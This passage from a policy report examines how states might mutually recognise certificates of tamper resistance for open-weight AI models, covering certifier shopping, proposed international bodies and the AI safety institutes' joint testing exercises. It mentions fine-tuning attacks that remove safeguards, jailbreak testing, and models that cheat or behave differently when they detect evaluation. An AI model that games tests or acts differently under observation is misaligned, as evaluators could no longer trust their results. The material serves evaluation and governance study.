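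A difference in harm measures is harder to resolve. If France measures willingness to answer and Japan measures dangerous skill, neither score limits the other, so gpt-oss could fail on one measure and pass on the other. The same budget can also buy different amounts of computing. At $2 an hour for each chip, $10,000 buys 5,000 chip-hours, but at $4 it buys only 2,500. Certifiers should therefore state the computing power and labour they allow as well as the price.

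The comparison also assumes that both certificates are true, which testing cannot prove. France might try five settings for each kind of attack while Japan tried 40. France's certificate would make the broader claim, but Japan might have better evidence about the one kind of attack that both covered. A recognition agreement should therefore set a minimum number of settings to try for each kind of attack.

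European governments have some experience of recognising each other's time-limited tests. France and Germany each certify products after an evaluation of fixed length. Under the *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement*, published by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, participants undertake to provide a "consistent and comparable level of assurance" so that they can trust each other's certificates. Version 2.0, *MRA of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates issued under a Fixed-time Certification Process*, is for government certifiers in the EU and the European Free Trade Association. A time limit makes the testers' effort easy to compare, but attackers can work for longer than the testers did.

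### When the developer chooses the certifier

If every state accepts every other state's certificate, a developer can choose the certifier most likely to approve its model. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) write in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that one purpose of making countries' rules consistent is to avoid "regulatory venue shopping" by international companies. Mutual recognition encourages such shopping if states' tests still differ in rigour.

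Even ten equally careful certifiers would create a problem. Suppose that each would wrongly pass a particular unsafe model 5% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the developer can keep applying until one of them passes it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance of at least one pass is therefore:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

If ten certifiers each wrongly pass an unsafe model 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, the model has a 40% chance of being certified by at least one of them, even though no certifier has lowered its standards. Stricter rules reduce this risk but can exclude safe models. In the table below, each certifier passes a safe model 90% of the time. The middle column assumes that errors are independent. The last column assumes that all ten certifiers share the result of one common test half the time and reach independent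 results otherwise.

| Rule for obtaining a certificate | Safe model passes (independent errors) | Unsafe model passes (independent errors) | Unsafe model passes (partly shared errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assigned certifier must pass it | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of ten must pass it | Nearly 100% | 40% | 23% |
| Any two of ten must pass it | Nearly 100% | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Two assigned certifiers must both pass it | 81% | 0.25% | 2.6% |
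| All ten must pass it | 35% | Almost 0% | 2.5% |

Certifiers that use the same flawed test will often make the same mistake, so a developer gains less by trying one after another. If all ten always gave the same result, ten applications would be no better for the developer than one. But shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. With partly shared errors, requiring approval from all ten certifiers instead of two assigned ones lowers the unsafe model's chance of passing only from 2.6% to 2.5%, while a safe model's chance falls from about 86% to 62%. Two certifiers with different methods would probably be more useful than ten with the same method.

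It also matters who picks the certifiers. If the developer can apply to all ten and keep the best two results, an unsafe model has an 8.6% chance of being certified, assuming the certifiers' errors are independent. If the agreement assigns two certifiers in advance, the chance is 0.25%. States could choose the two by lot, perhaps excluding the developer's home state from one of the places.

Developers should also have to disclose failed applications. With the same independent error rates, a pass on the first attempt is 18 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, but a pass after three failures is about 48 times as likely for an unsafe model. If nobody reported the failures, the two certificates would look identical, even though another state should be more suspicious of the second model than it was before any testing.

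A developer could evade a disclosure rule by changing a few weights after a failure, which would give the files a different hash, and presenting them as a new model. To prevent this, certifiers would have to keep a shared record of related versions and ask what the developer had done to fix the problem. Some failures would still escape the record. Companies such as Applus+ offer evaluations before the official process begins, and a developer could test privately with several laboratories and apply only where it expected to pass. Private testing can lead the developer to improve the model, but it can also teach the developer how to pass one certifier's test.

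Some certifiers would be less careful than others. Suppose nine would pass the unsafe model 1% of the time and the tenth would pass it 30% of the time. The average is 3.9%, but a developer who knows which certifier is lax has a 30% chance of getting the model certified with a single application. A certifier that earns fees from developers may attract more business by being lenient. The CCRA's reassessments are meant to find weak certifiers, but one that became careless soon after an assessment could keep issuing certificates for almost five years. An AI agreement would need more frequent checks, such as sending all the certifiers the same model with a known weakness and comparing their results.

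### Withdrawing recognition after release

When a regulator learns that a foreign certifier approved a dangerous toaster, it can stop shops selling it and order the manufacturer to recall those already sold. Some people will ignore the recall, but shops will stop selling the toaster. If Japan learned that a French certifier had passed an open-weight model with weak safeguards, it could withdraw recognition and require Japanese hosts and public bodies to stop using the model, but people could still copy the files.

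The CCRA's remedies also mainly affect future decisions. A member can refuse a disputed certificate or leave the arrangement, and either step might make a certifier more careful next time. But states have more reason to catch mistakes before release with open weights than with ordinary products.

A recognition agreement could include a waiting period for the most capable models. The certifier would share its results with the other members, which would then have perhaps 30 days to object or to run additional attacks on the model, using the certifier's own computers. An objection should trigger a test by a second, assigned certifier, whose result would decide the matter. If a single objection could block the release, the agreement would have the same fault as a rule requiring all ten certifiers to pass a model.

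The waiting period would work only if the developer's home state banned publication until the period ended, so it would not delay developers in countries outside the agreement.

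## The view that an international body should set the standard

A recognition agreement binds only the states that join it, and a state whose developers gain from publishing weights freely has little reason to join. An international body could put states that stay outside at a disadvantage. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), which would cover all AI except systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

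The IAIO would certify states, not companies or models. It would judge whether a state had put international safety standards into its law and could enforce them, and participating states would restrict trade with any state that failed. If the standards covered tamper resistance, the home state's certificate would be the one that counted, provided the IAIO had certified that state. Japan, for example, would not have to assess French certifiers itself, because the IAIO would already have assessed the French system.

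### How the body would certify a state

Under the proposal's sketch of the standards, a certified state would license companies that do large training runs, data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, and the development and release of any model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP. The threshold for models is a tenth of the EU's. Trager and colleagues offer it as an example and expect it to change as training becomes more efficient. Before training, a developer would tell its national regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside body would then evaluate the model's risks.

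National regulators would supervise the companies, and the IAIO would audit the regulators. This is partly to protect secrets, since international inspectors who examined the leading companies could pass the companies' methods to rival states. Secrecy matters less for weights that a developer is about to publish, but the developer's training methods would still be sensitive. A country without the staff to supervise its own companies could ask the IAIO to monitor them, though the country would have to impose any penalties itself.

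The audit would have to look beyond the wording of the law. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, also judges whether a country's system achieves 11 defined outcomes. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. For open-weight models, auditors could check how often national certifiers had refused a release and whether any developer had published without permission.

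Under the sketch, regulators would require security measures that prevent impermissible fine-tuning, but a developer cannot provide these once anyone can download the weights. Applied literally, the rule would stop certified states from allowing any open release above the threshold. The IAIO could instead write a separate standard requiring a stated level of tamper resistance, but its members would first have to agree on a test for it.

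### Trade penalties and their precedents

Participating states would ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic version of the scheme, in which each country chooses whether to impose these restrictions, and a strong version, in which a country must write them into its own law before the IAIO will certify it.

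The strong version addresses a common weakness of international agreements. A state that punishes a violator loses some trade, so each state would prefer to leave it to others. If the restrictions are already law, they apply unless someone makes the effort to remove them. But fewer states might join on those terms. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a country with a large market left, others might follow and the agreement could weaken or collapse.

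The idea comes from three existing systems, in which an international body assesses states and leaves enforcement to other states.

| Field | What the international body does | What other states can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits states' safety oversight and publishes the results | Ban a failing state's airlines |
| Shipping | The International Maritime Organization audits states against its standards | Detain a failing state's ships or refuse them entry |
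| Finance | The FATF evaluates controls on money laundering and lists states with weak ones | Restrict or scrutinise financial dealings with a listed state |
| AI (proposed) | The IAIO would certify states' regulation | Ban goods that rely on a failing state's AI and withhold chips |

These systems offer help as well as penalties. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

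Aviation also has a working rule for whose certificate should count. Chinese law recognises a foreign state's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if that state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. China can therefore accept an American certificate without adopting American rules. Similar laws for AI would let China and France accept each other's certificates of tamper resistance if both countries' requirements met an international minimum. No such minimum appears to exist yet.

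### What trade penalties could do about a free download

When the United States bans an unsafe airline, its aircraft stop landing at American airports, so the penalty also removes the danger. A ban on goods from a state that allows unsafe open releases does not keep the weights out, because people can download them without import permission. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products. For open weights, the penalty would have to work mainly by giving the home state a reason to require a test before release.

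In an earlier example with invented figures, a home state gained 10 overall from a release that did harm of 90 in other countries. A trade penalty would deter that state if:

q × P > G

*G* is what the home state gains from allowing the release, *P* is what the penalty would cost it, and *q* is the chance that other states impose the penalty. Suppose *G* is 10. If the penalty were certain, it would have to cost more than 10 to deter the home state. If the home state thought the chance was one in four, the penalty would have to cost more than 40. The states imposing the penalty would also lose some trade, which makes a large threat less believable.

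Threatening to withhold chips is less effective against China because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips for other reasons. The United States could offer to lift those restrictions, but Trager and colleagues expect certification to be a necessary condition for receiving chips, not a sufficient one, so China might change its rules on open releases and still not get them. China also has a good deal to lose by changing its rules. Homeland Security News Wire argues that publishing weights has worked well for China under American export controls because it encourages innovation at home and spreads Chinese models abroad.

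A ban on goods could have more effect, since it would also cover products that other countries build on the model. If the IAIO refused to certify China, Rakuten could not sell participating states a product based on Rakuten AI 3.0, because that model derives from DeepSeek V3. Exporters would have a reason to avoid weights from uncertified states. But customs officials would need a reliable record of each model's ancestry. The timber industry keeps similar records to trace wood from certified forests, but a publisher can disguise a model's origin by editing a file. The ban would also punish Japanese companies for the Chinese government's decision.

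Some developers could escape the penalties entirely by moving to a small uncertified state that exports very little. Without chips, they would struggle to train a large model there, but they could still fine-tune one that a certified state had approved and publish the result without safeguards.

Penalties could therefore make the publishing state more likely to control releases, but they couldn't replace controls on downloads. If deterrence failed once, the weights would be public and no trade ban would recall them. Members might also hesitate to withdraw a whole country's certificate over one model that its regulator had misjudged. Graded penalties would be easier to use, and the FATF already keeps separate "grey" and "black" lists.

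### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that differs greatly from the IAIO. China had proposed WAICO a year earlier, and no country had formally announced membership before the signing, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

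The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. That makes 37 signatories. Neither the United States nor any EU member is among the signatories named in these reports.

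The official summary of the founding agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI's development beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body whose members include Russia and Kazakhstan, is more specific and says WAICO is to harmonise technical standards, help AI systems work together and support an open-source ecosystem.

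Neither summary mentions testing or certifying models. The organisation could still take on that role, but there is no evidence of it so far. When China proposed the organisation in 2025, a foreign ministry official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Guidelines could eventually include a test of tamper resistance, but a government or laboratory would still have to run it and act on the result.

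WAICO might also find it awkward to refuse open releases while promoting open source. Homeland Security News Wire describes WAICO as a way to spread Chinese models abroad, but adds that an institution able to spread the models could also ration them. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's promise of easier exports among members resembles the trade incentive in the IAIO proposal, but the reported benefit comes with membership, whereas IAIO members would have to meet a safety standard.

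### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most capable developers, have also started to discuss AI directly. Trump and Xi agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue at their meeting in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Applying that aim to open-weight models would require some limit on releases, since any non-state actor can download the weights.

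After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced that the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits and that they would create a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. They differ mainly in that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither mentions shared tests or recognizing each other's certificates. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the next exchange would take place by November. It is unclear whether it did.

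The incident channel is also at an early stage. The American announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *US and China Agree on a Communication Channel for AI Incidents* (2026), a report in Greek. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

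Such an agreement could help certifiers a little, because they also need a definition of serious harm. But the channel would be used after something had gone wrong, when it would be too late to reverse an open release. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

### Rival bodies, slow treaties and capture

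Two competing organisations could recreate the problem that an international body is supposed to solve. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wants the United States to develop shared evaluation and security standards with Europe and other democratic allies. If those allies set up one certifying body and WAICO became another, Germany might accept only the first body's certificates and Kazakhstan only the second's. Each country might suspect the body it rejected of favouring developers from that body's member countries.

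In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack argue that limited agreement among a few major players could be enough to begin, because trade incentives would bring in others. This is plausible for a small country that depends on access to large markets, but less so for China, which has a large market and now an organisation of its own. The NTIA, an American government agency, warned in an earlier report that the risks of open weights would persist, whatever the United States did, unless other capable countries also restricted them. A body with 100 members but without China would not cover many of the most capable open-weight models.

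Treaties can also take years to negotiate. Trager and colleagues think states could agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a summit, perhaps without a treaty. They point out that the International Organization for Standardization and ICANN, which manages the internet's domain name system, began without one. WAICO's founders did sign a treaty, just under a year after China proposed the organization.

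Keeping the standard up to date would probably be harder than founding the body. Attackers can find new ways to remove safeguards within months, so the standard would always be out of date if every member had to approve each new test. Members could instead agree on how much harm to tolerate and let a technical panel add new attacks to the tests. The International Civil Aviation Organization already relies on technical panels that draw on the industry's expertise.

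An international panel would be vulnerable to capture, because a few companies have much of the relevant knowledge. Developers of open-weight models would want an easy test, while developers of closed models might want one so hard that no open model could pass, which would rid them of free competitors. Governments could have the same motives as the companies in their countries.

Trager and colleagues would give board seats to states with advanced AI industries, other states, and technical and civil society experts. They cite the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic groups equal voting power. Equal votes would stop developers from outvoting everyone else, but the other groups would still need enough expertise to challenge what developers told them. The International Atomic Energy Agency instead reserves board places for the states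 most advanced in nuclear technology. This helps keep powerful states involved, but it gives them more say over rules that apply to them.

### An agreement limited to the gravest risks

An agreement would be easier to reach if it covered only the most serious dangers. American law cannot easily reach companies and users abroad, so MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press, calls for cooperation, particularly with China, on risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Under a narrow agreement, each home state might promise to block the release of any model that could be fine-tuned, within an agreed budget, to provide serious help with a biological weapon. Each state would keep its own rules on everything else, including copyright and political content.

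Only states with developers able to build such models would have to join at first, and they might do so without the threat of a trade penalty. Trager and colleagues observe that the permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to stop smaller actors from using AI to threaten them, and mention open-source models as one way this could happen. Bessent and the Chinese Commerce Ministry's spokesperson have both raised a similar concern about non-state actors.

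Biological weapons are probably the best place to start, because an engineered disease could easily spread to the country that published the model. If 40 of the harm in the earlier example had fallen at home instead of 10, the release would have left the home state 20 worse off, giving it reason to refuse even without outside pressure. Agreement on cyberattacks is harder because governments use hacking tools themselves and may not want to show a rival how they test for them.

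Even a narrow agreement would require each government to trust the other's test results. That would be especially hard with biological tests, because publishing the details would help the people the tests are meant to stop.

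## Whether the network of AI safety institutes could supply a common test

Governments cannot rely on each other's certificates until they agree on how to test a model. The group most likely to write a common test is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which brings together official bodies that evaluate AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published three joint testing exercises and guidance on running tests. But they do not appear to have jointly tested whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, and nothing they have agreed to lets the Network certify a model.

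### From AI safety to measurement

The members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It grew out of a statement governments signed at a summit in Seoul that May. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Seoul statement set no specific goals but listed activities that cooperation "may include", such as exchanging evaluations or developing them together.

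In the founding document of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, its *Mission Statement* (2024), the members planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. They would work towards common best practices for testing, perhaps by holding joint exercises and sharing results from tests at home, and their work on guidance would look for shared ways to interpret results. They would do this "in line with our mandates" and, in most cases, only "as appropriate". No member promised to share a particular result or to act on another member's findings.

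Shortly before the Network launched, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it was more a gathering of separate bodies than a single organization. It had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. It also did not set standards, although they thought its members could build agreement that formal standards bodies might later use.

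The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and adopted its present name, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measuring AI. A narrower technical purpose may help governments with different politics agree on how to measure tamper resistance, but it probably makes them less likely to decide together how much is enough.

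In February 2026 the network's members published eight areas of agreement and five open questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that tests should in principle be repeatable, and that evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to replicate the results. These statements of good practice don't oblige any member to rely on a result it has replicated.

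### What the joint exercises found

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each member's role in the three published exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual benchmark | United States, UK and Singapore |
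| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests and attempts to trick the model, in ten languages | Singapore, with separate tests by Japan and Australia |
| Agents, July 2025 | Unnamed open and closed models | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking puzzles | Singapore, the UK, the EU and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea |

The pilot gives the clearest evidence on whether institutes in different countries can reproduce a result, because three of them ran the same benchmarks on the same open-weight model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore first measured an accuracy of 89.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the United States measured 96.4%. Both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes shared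 their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how long they allowed those answers to be. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%, and the UK's was 94.8%.

The correction looks more serious when measured by wrong answers, which fell from 10.1% to 3.8%. A harm score can be a similarly small share of responses. If a software setting had led one institute to measure a harm score of 0.038 and another 0.101, a threshold of 0.10 would have passed the model in one country and failed it in the other.

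The institutes also got different scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, but this time nobody had made a mistake. The United States measured 82.7 out of 100, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts, while the others used basic instructions. Tests of tamper resistance would face the same problem, since testers who spend longer refining an attack will usually do more damage. A common protocol would therefore have to specify how much effort testers put in as well as which attacks they use.

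The language exercise came closer to testing safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules). On average, human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five categories.

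A third model also graded the responses, and its verdicts differed from the annotators' by more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The gap was 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the grader missed that the tested model had given a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway. If 12% of a model's replies were harmful and the grader missed a third of them, a certifier with a harm limit of 0.10 would record a score of 0.08 and wrongly pass the model.

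National law also affected the verdicts. Canada's institute found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for misuse under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there. This is another reason to begin a common test with the most serious dangers, which members are more likely to treat alike.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the agent exercise's fraud and leakage tests, the two models behaved safely in only about 46% and 23% of tasks. Two other models graded these tests. The graders disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient.

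In the hacking part of that exercise, each model made ten attempts at every puzzle. For 45 of the 79 puzzles in the InterCode benchmark, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so even a single institute could have got different results from one run to the next. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This suggests that a certificate should be based on several repetitions of each test, although fine-tuning attacks might need a different number.

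In this part, the UK, the EU and Australia ran the same baseline tests, then each varied different settings, such as the randomness of the model's output or the length of its answers. Dividing up the variations was a sensible way to learn what affects a test, but it told them less about whether one institute could independently confirm another's result.

### Who can repeat a test

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, annotated responses in the language exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks, with the tools they needed, for the agent exercise. There is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. By contrast, the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, which others had designed.

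Adan and colleagues acknowledge that these roles do not show that Kenya would be unable to run a test alone. But recognition would require the Network to find out whether it could. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluation depends on being able to run and repeat tests, publish the findings without undue influence, and keep the work going over time. A member that can only read another institute's report has to trust the result without checking it.

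The United States remains a member of the network and hosted the San Diego meeting. It helped lead the pilot, but the reports on the language and agent exercises do not name it as a participant. The published exercises therefore provide little evidence of how closely its current methods match those of the other members.

None of the three exercises appears to have included a fine-tuning attack. The pilot measured ordinary abilities, and the later exercises tried to misuse models through prompts, tasks and malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages. In the notation of the first section, the institutes have practised measuring *h*(θ), the harm score of a model as its developer published it, but a certificate of tamper resistance depends on *h*(*a*(θ)), the score after an attack has changed the weights.

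The difference matters because the attack is a small training run, and its result can vary with details such as the random seed. The pilot shows that institutes can reconcile their measurements of a fixed set of weights, but not how closely they would agree if each ran its own attack.

### What the 2026 guidance covers

The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and have software, often another language model, grade the answers. Most of the tests it covers measure what a model can do.

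Much of the advice would suit a test of tamper resistance. Evaluators should decide in advance what they want to measure and why. They should score every model's output by the same criteria and check automatic graders against human judgements. They should record the exact model version, the settings, the code and whether the safeguards were on. They should do a small trial run to catch mistakes before the full run, and read transcripts afterwards for signs that the model cheated or behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

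The guidance also recommends separating the questions used to tune a test from those used to report the result. As a starting point, evaluators would tune on 70–80% of the questions and report results on the remaining 20–30%. Testers of tamper resistance could similarly choose their fine-tuning settings on one set of dangerous requests and measure harm on another. If they used the same set for both, they might pick a setting that happened to work well on those requests, and so overstate the harm.

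Holding back questions makes the result less precise, however. Suppose a certifier has 200 dangerous requests and holds back 50. If the attacked model would answer 10% of all such requests usefully, the standard error of the measured score is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 50) ≈ 0.042

About 95% of measured scores would then fall between 0.02 and 0.18, which is far too wide for a threshold of 0.10. To narrow the range to between 0.07 and 0.13, the certifier would need to hold back about 384 requests. Under the guidance, evaluators should use such calculations to decide how many questions they need.

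The largest gap for certification is that the guidance excludes safeguard and red-team testing, even automated tests that measure refusals, so it offers no agreed set of attacks. It discusses cost in terms of evaluators' budgets, although an attack budget should reflect attackers' resources. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help certifiers choose a threshold.

The guidance also excludes studies of whether a model helps people do something better than they could with, say, an internet search, and specialist assessments of whether a model can work at a professional level. Both could matter a great deal to a certifier judging whether a fine-tuned model helps someone make a weapon. The members may cover these subjects later, but the priority they announced in Seoul was further guidance on AI agents.

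Individual members have since answered three of the open questions from February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. France's advised evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision a test will inform, and to look more closely only if a quick test finds something. Canada's favoured sharing as much as possible about aims and methods while withholding dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. The other two questions were whether every test needs an explicit account of how harm would occur, and how far evaluators should follow a standard report template.

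For certification, the hardest of the five is what to share, because the details that would convince a foreign government could also help attackers.

### The case for recognition and the obstacles

*Safer together*, an article published on the OECD.AI policy site shortly before the Network's launch, argues that members could recognise each other's safety evaluations, so that a model tested by one institute would gain credibility with all of them. The article also suggests that institutes could specialise, some in technical evaluations and others in responding to incidents.

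CSIS proposes a looser arrangement in which countries measure models on the same scale but set their own limits. An institute might report a model's harm score after attacks costing $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and each government would decide which scores to accept. This is close to accepting another state's test data without accepting its verdict. It would also suit the Network's present role, since Adan, Guest and Araujo think the acceptable level of risk is a question of values that the Network should leave to others.

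Even a perfect common test would not give the institutes power to certify. *AI Safety Institutes*, another article on OECD.AI, also warns that differences in the institutes' legal mandates can make it harder to share data. A developer might voluntarily let the UK's institute test a model before release, but object if the results went to the EU's AI Office, which can impose fines. Adan, Guest and Araujo likewise expect companies to be less willing to cooperate if they know an institute will pass on its findings.

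Public weights ease this problem because the AI Office can run its own test. But any agreement to share results before release would still have to address it.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle when testing for the most dangerous abilities. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons may reveal classified knowledge, and governments may share them only with close intelligence partners. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest secure channels like those national financial intelligence units use to exchange information. Institutes could also keep their questions secret, run separate tests on the same weights and exchange only the scores. That would protect the questions but make it hard to find out why scores differed. In the pilot, the institutes could explain differences only because they shared their code and logs.

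Specialisation saves work but makes members depend on each other. If only one institute could test for biological risks and its government left the Network, the others would lose that ability at once. *Safer together* acknowledges that political changes or diplomatic tensions could end cooperation. Having at least two institutes able to run each important test, and giving other members copies of the code, would partly reduce this risk. This would take more work than full specialisation, but much less than having all ten institutes do everything.

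NIST, which houses the American institute, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. It also wanted the institute's participation to reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". A government asked to accept an American finding about a Chinese or American model could reasonably wonder whether those aims had affected the result.

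Every member of the Network has national interests, and the American institute can pursue its own and still measure a model accurately. NIST also said the institute would support international methods based on rigorous measurement. American work is already part of the Network's common approach, because the 2026 guidance builds on a NIST document about automated testing. The best protection for other members would be to repeat American tests themselves, which public weights make possible.

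Not every member of the Network could supply a common test, and tiered membership is one way to deal with unequal resources. Adan, Guest and Araujo propose core members with full voting rights, associate members that join working groups, and observers that contribute expertise. Under a recognition scheme, core members could issue test results while associates only accepted them, as some countries in the Common Criteria arrangement accept certificates without issuing any. The tiers might also give a limited role to organisations from countries outside the Network, including China.

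Tiers could also make existing inequalities permanent. Adan and colleagues (2026) found that African researchers often supplied data, languages and tasks for AI evaluations while institutions elsewhere controlled the infrastructure and the rules. A country that joined as an associate might have to accept certificates for years without gaining the means to check them. To avoid this, the Network could give associates computing time, help them repeat a few tests each year, and offer them a clear route to core membership.

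### The steps to recognition

At least five steps separate the joint exercises from a system in which one member could rely on another's certificate. The Network has not announced a plan for these steps, so the sequence is inferred from the obstacles above and from how governments recognise tests in other fields.

| Step | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agree on a shared protocol | Partly taken: guidance exists for automated tests, but not for fine-tuning attacks |
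| Compare institutes blind on the same weights | Not taken: the pilot used the same weights, but the institutes worked together |
| Have institutes review each other's competence | No formal scheme appears to exist |
| Give foreign results a legal status in each state | Not taken for tamper resistance |
| Agree on a rule for disputes | No rule appears to exist |

A protocol for tamper resistance would need to specify the data for each attack and the number of repetitions, as well as the attacks, budget and harm measure. Institutes should register their plans before testing, so that none can change its method after seeing an unwelcome result. The pilot's participants discussed registration as a way to make their conclusions easier to compare.

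In a blind comparison, each institute would attack the same files and send its scores to a coordinator before seeing anyone else's. The technical teams in the pilot instead met weekly and corrected their code together. That helped them improve the tests, but it could not show how often the institutes would agree if a release depended on each one's first answer.

The choice of models would matter as much as the secrecy. None of the models in TamperBench would have met even a lenient threshold, so institutes testing them would probably fail them all, and the institutes would agree perfectly even if their measurements were poor. A useful comparison would include models close to the threshold, perhaps ones the coordinator had altered for the purpose.

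It would also have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two institutes each test 20 models and pass 14 of them, and they reach the same verdict on 16. They agree 80% of the time. But if each had passed 70% of the models at random, they would still have agreed on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of them. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

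*P* is the observed agreement and *C* the agreement expected by chance. The two institutes achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which would be a weak basis for accepting each other's certificates. The coordinator should also compare their harm scores, because scores of 0.09 and 0.11 lead to opposite verdicts but may reflect nearly identical findings.

Members would also need to inspect one another, because similar scores would not prove that an institute could keep up its standards. Reviewers could follow an institute through a complete test of a real model, as the Common Criteria arrangement requires for new certifiers. They would check that its staff could run the attacks without outside help, that it kept the weights secure before release and that the developer had not influenced the verdict. For tests involving classified information, the reviewers might have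 to come from countries that already share intelligence.

The institutes cannot give their own findings legal force in another country, so governments would have to do that. A government might begin by accepting a certificate from any reviewed institute when it buys an AI service.

Finally, members would need a procedure for resolving disagreements between two institutes about a model. The two institutes could first exchange code and logs, which was enough to explain the gap in the mathematics scores. If that failed, a third institute chosen at random could repeat the test within a fixed time while the developer held back the release. Sometimes both institutes would have followed the protocol correctly but reached different results because it left open a choice, such as how long to spend refining an attack. The members would then have to amend the protocol to prevent the same dispute over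 the next model.

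## Whether Chinese releases could be certified

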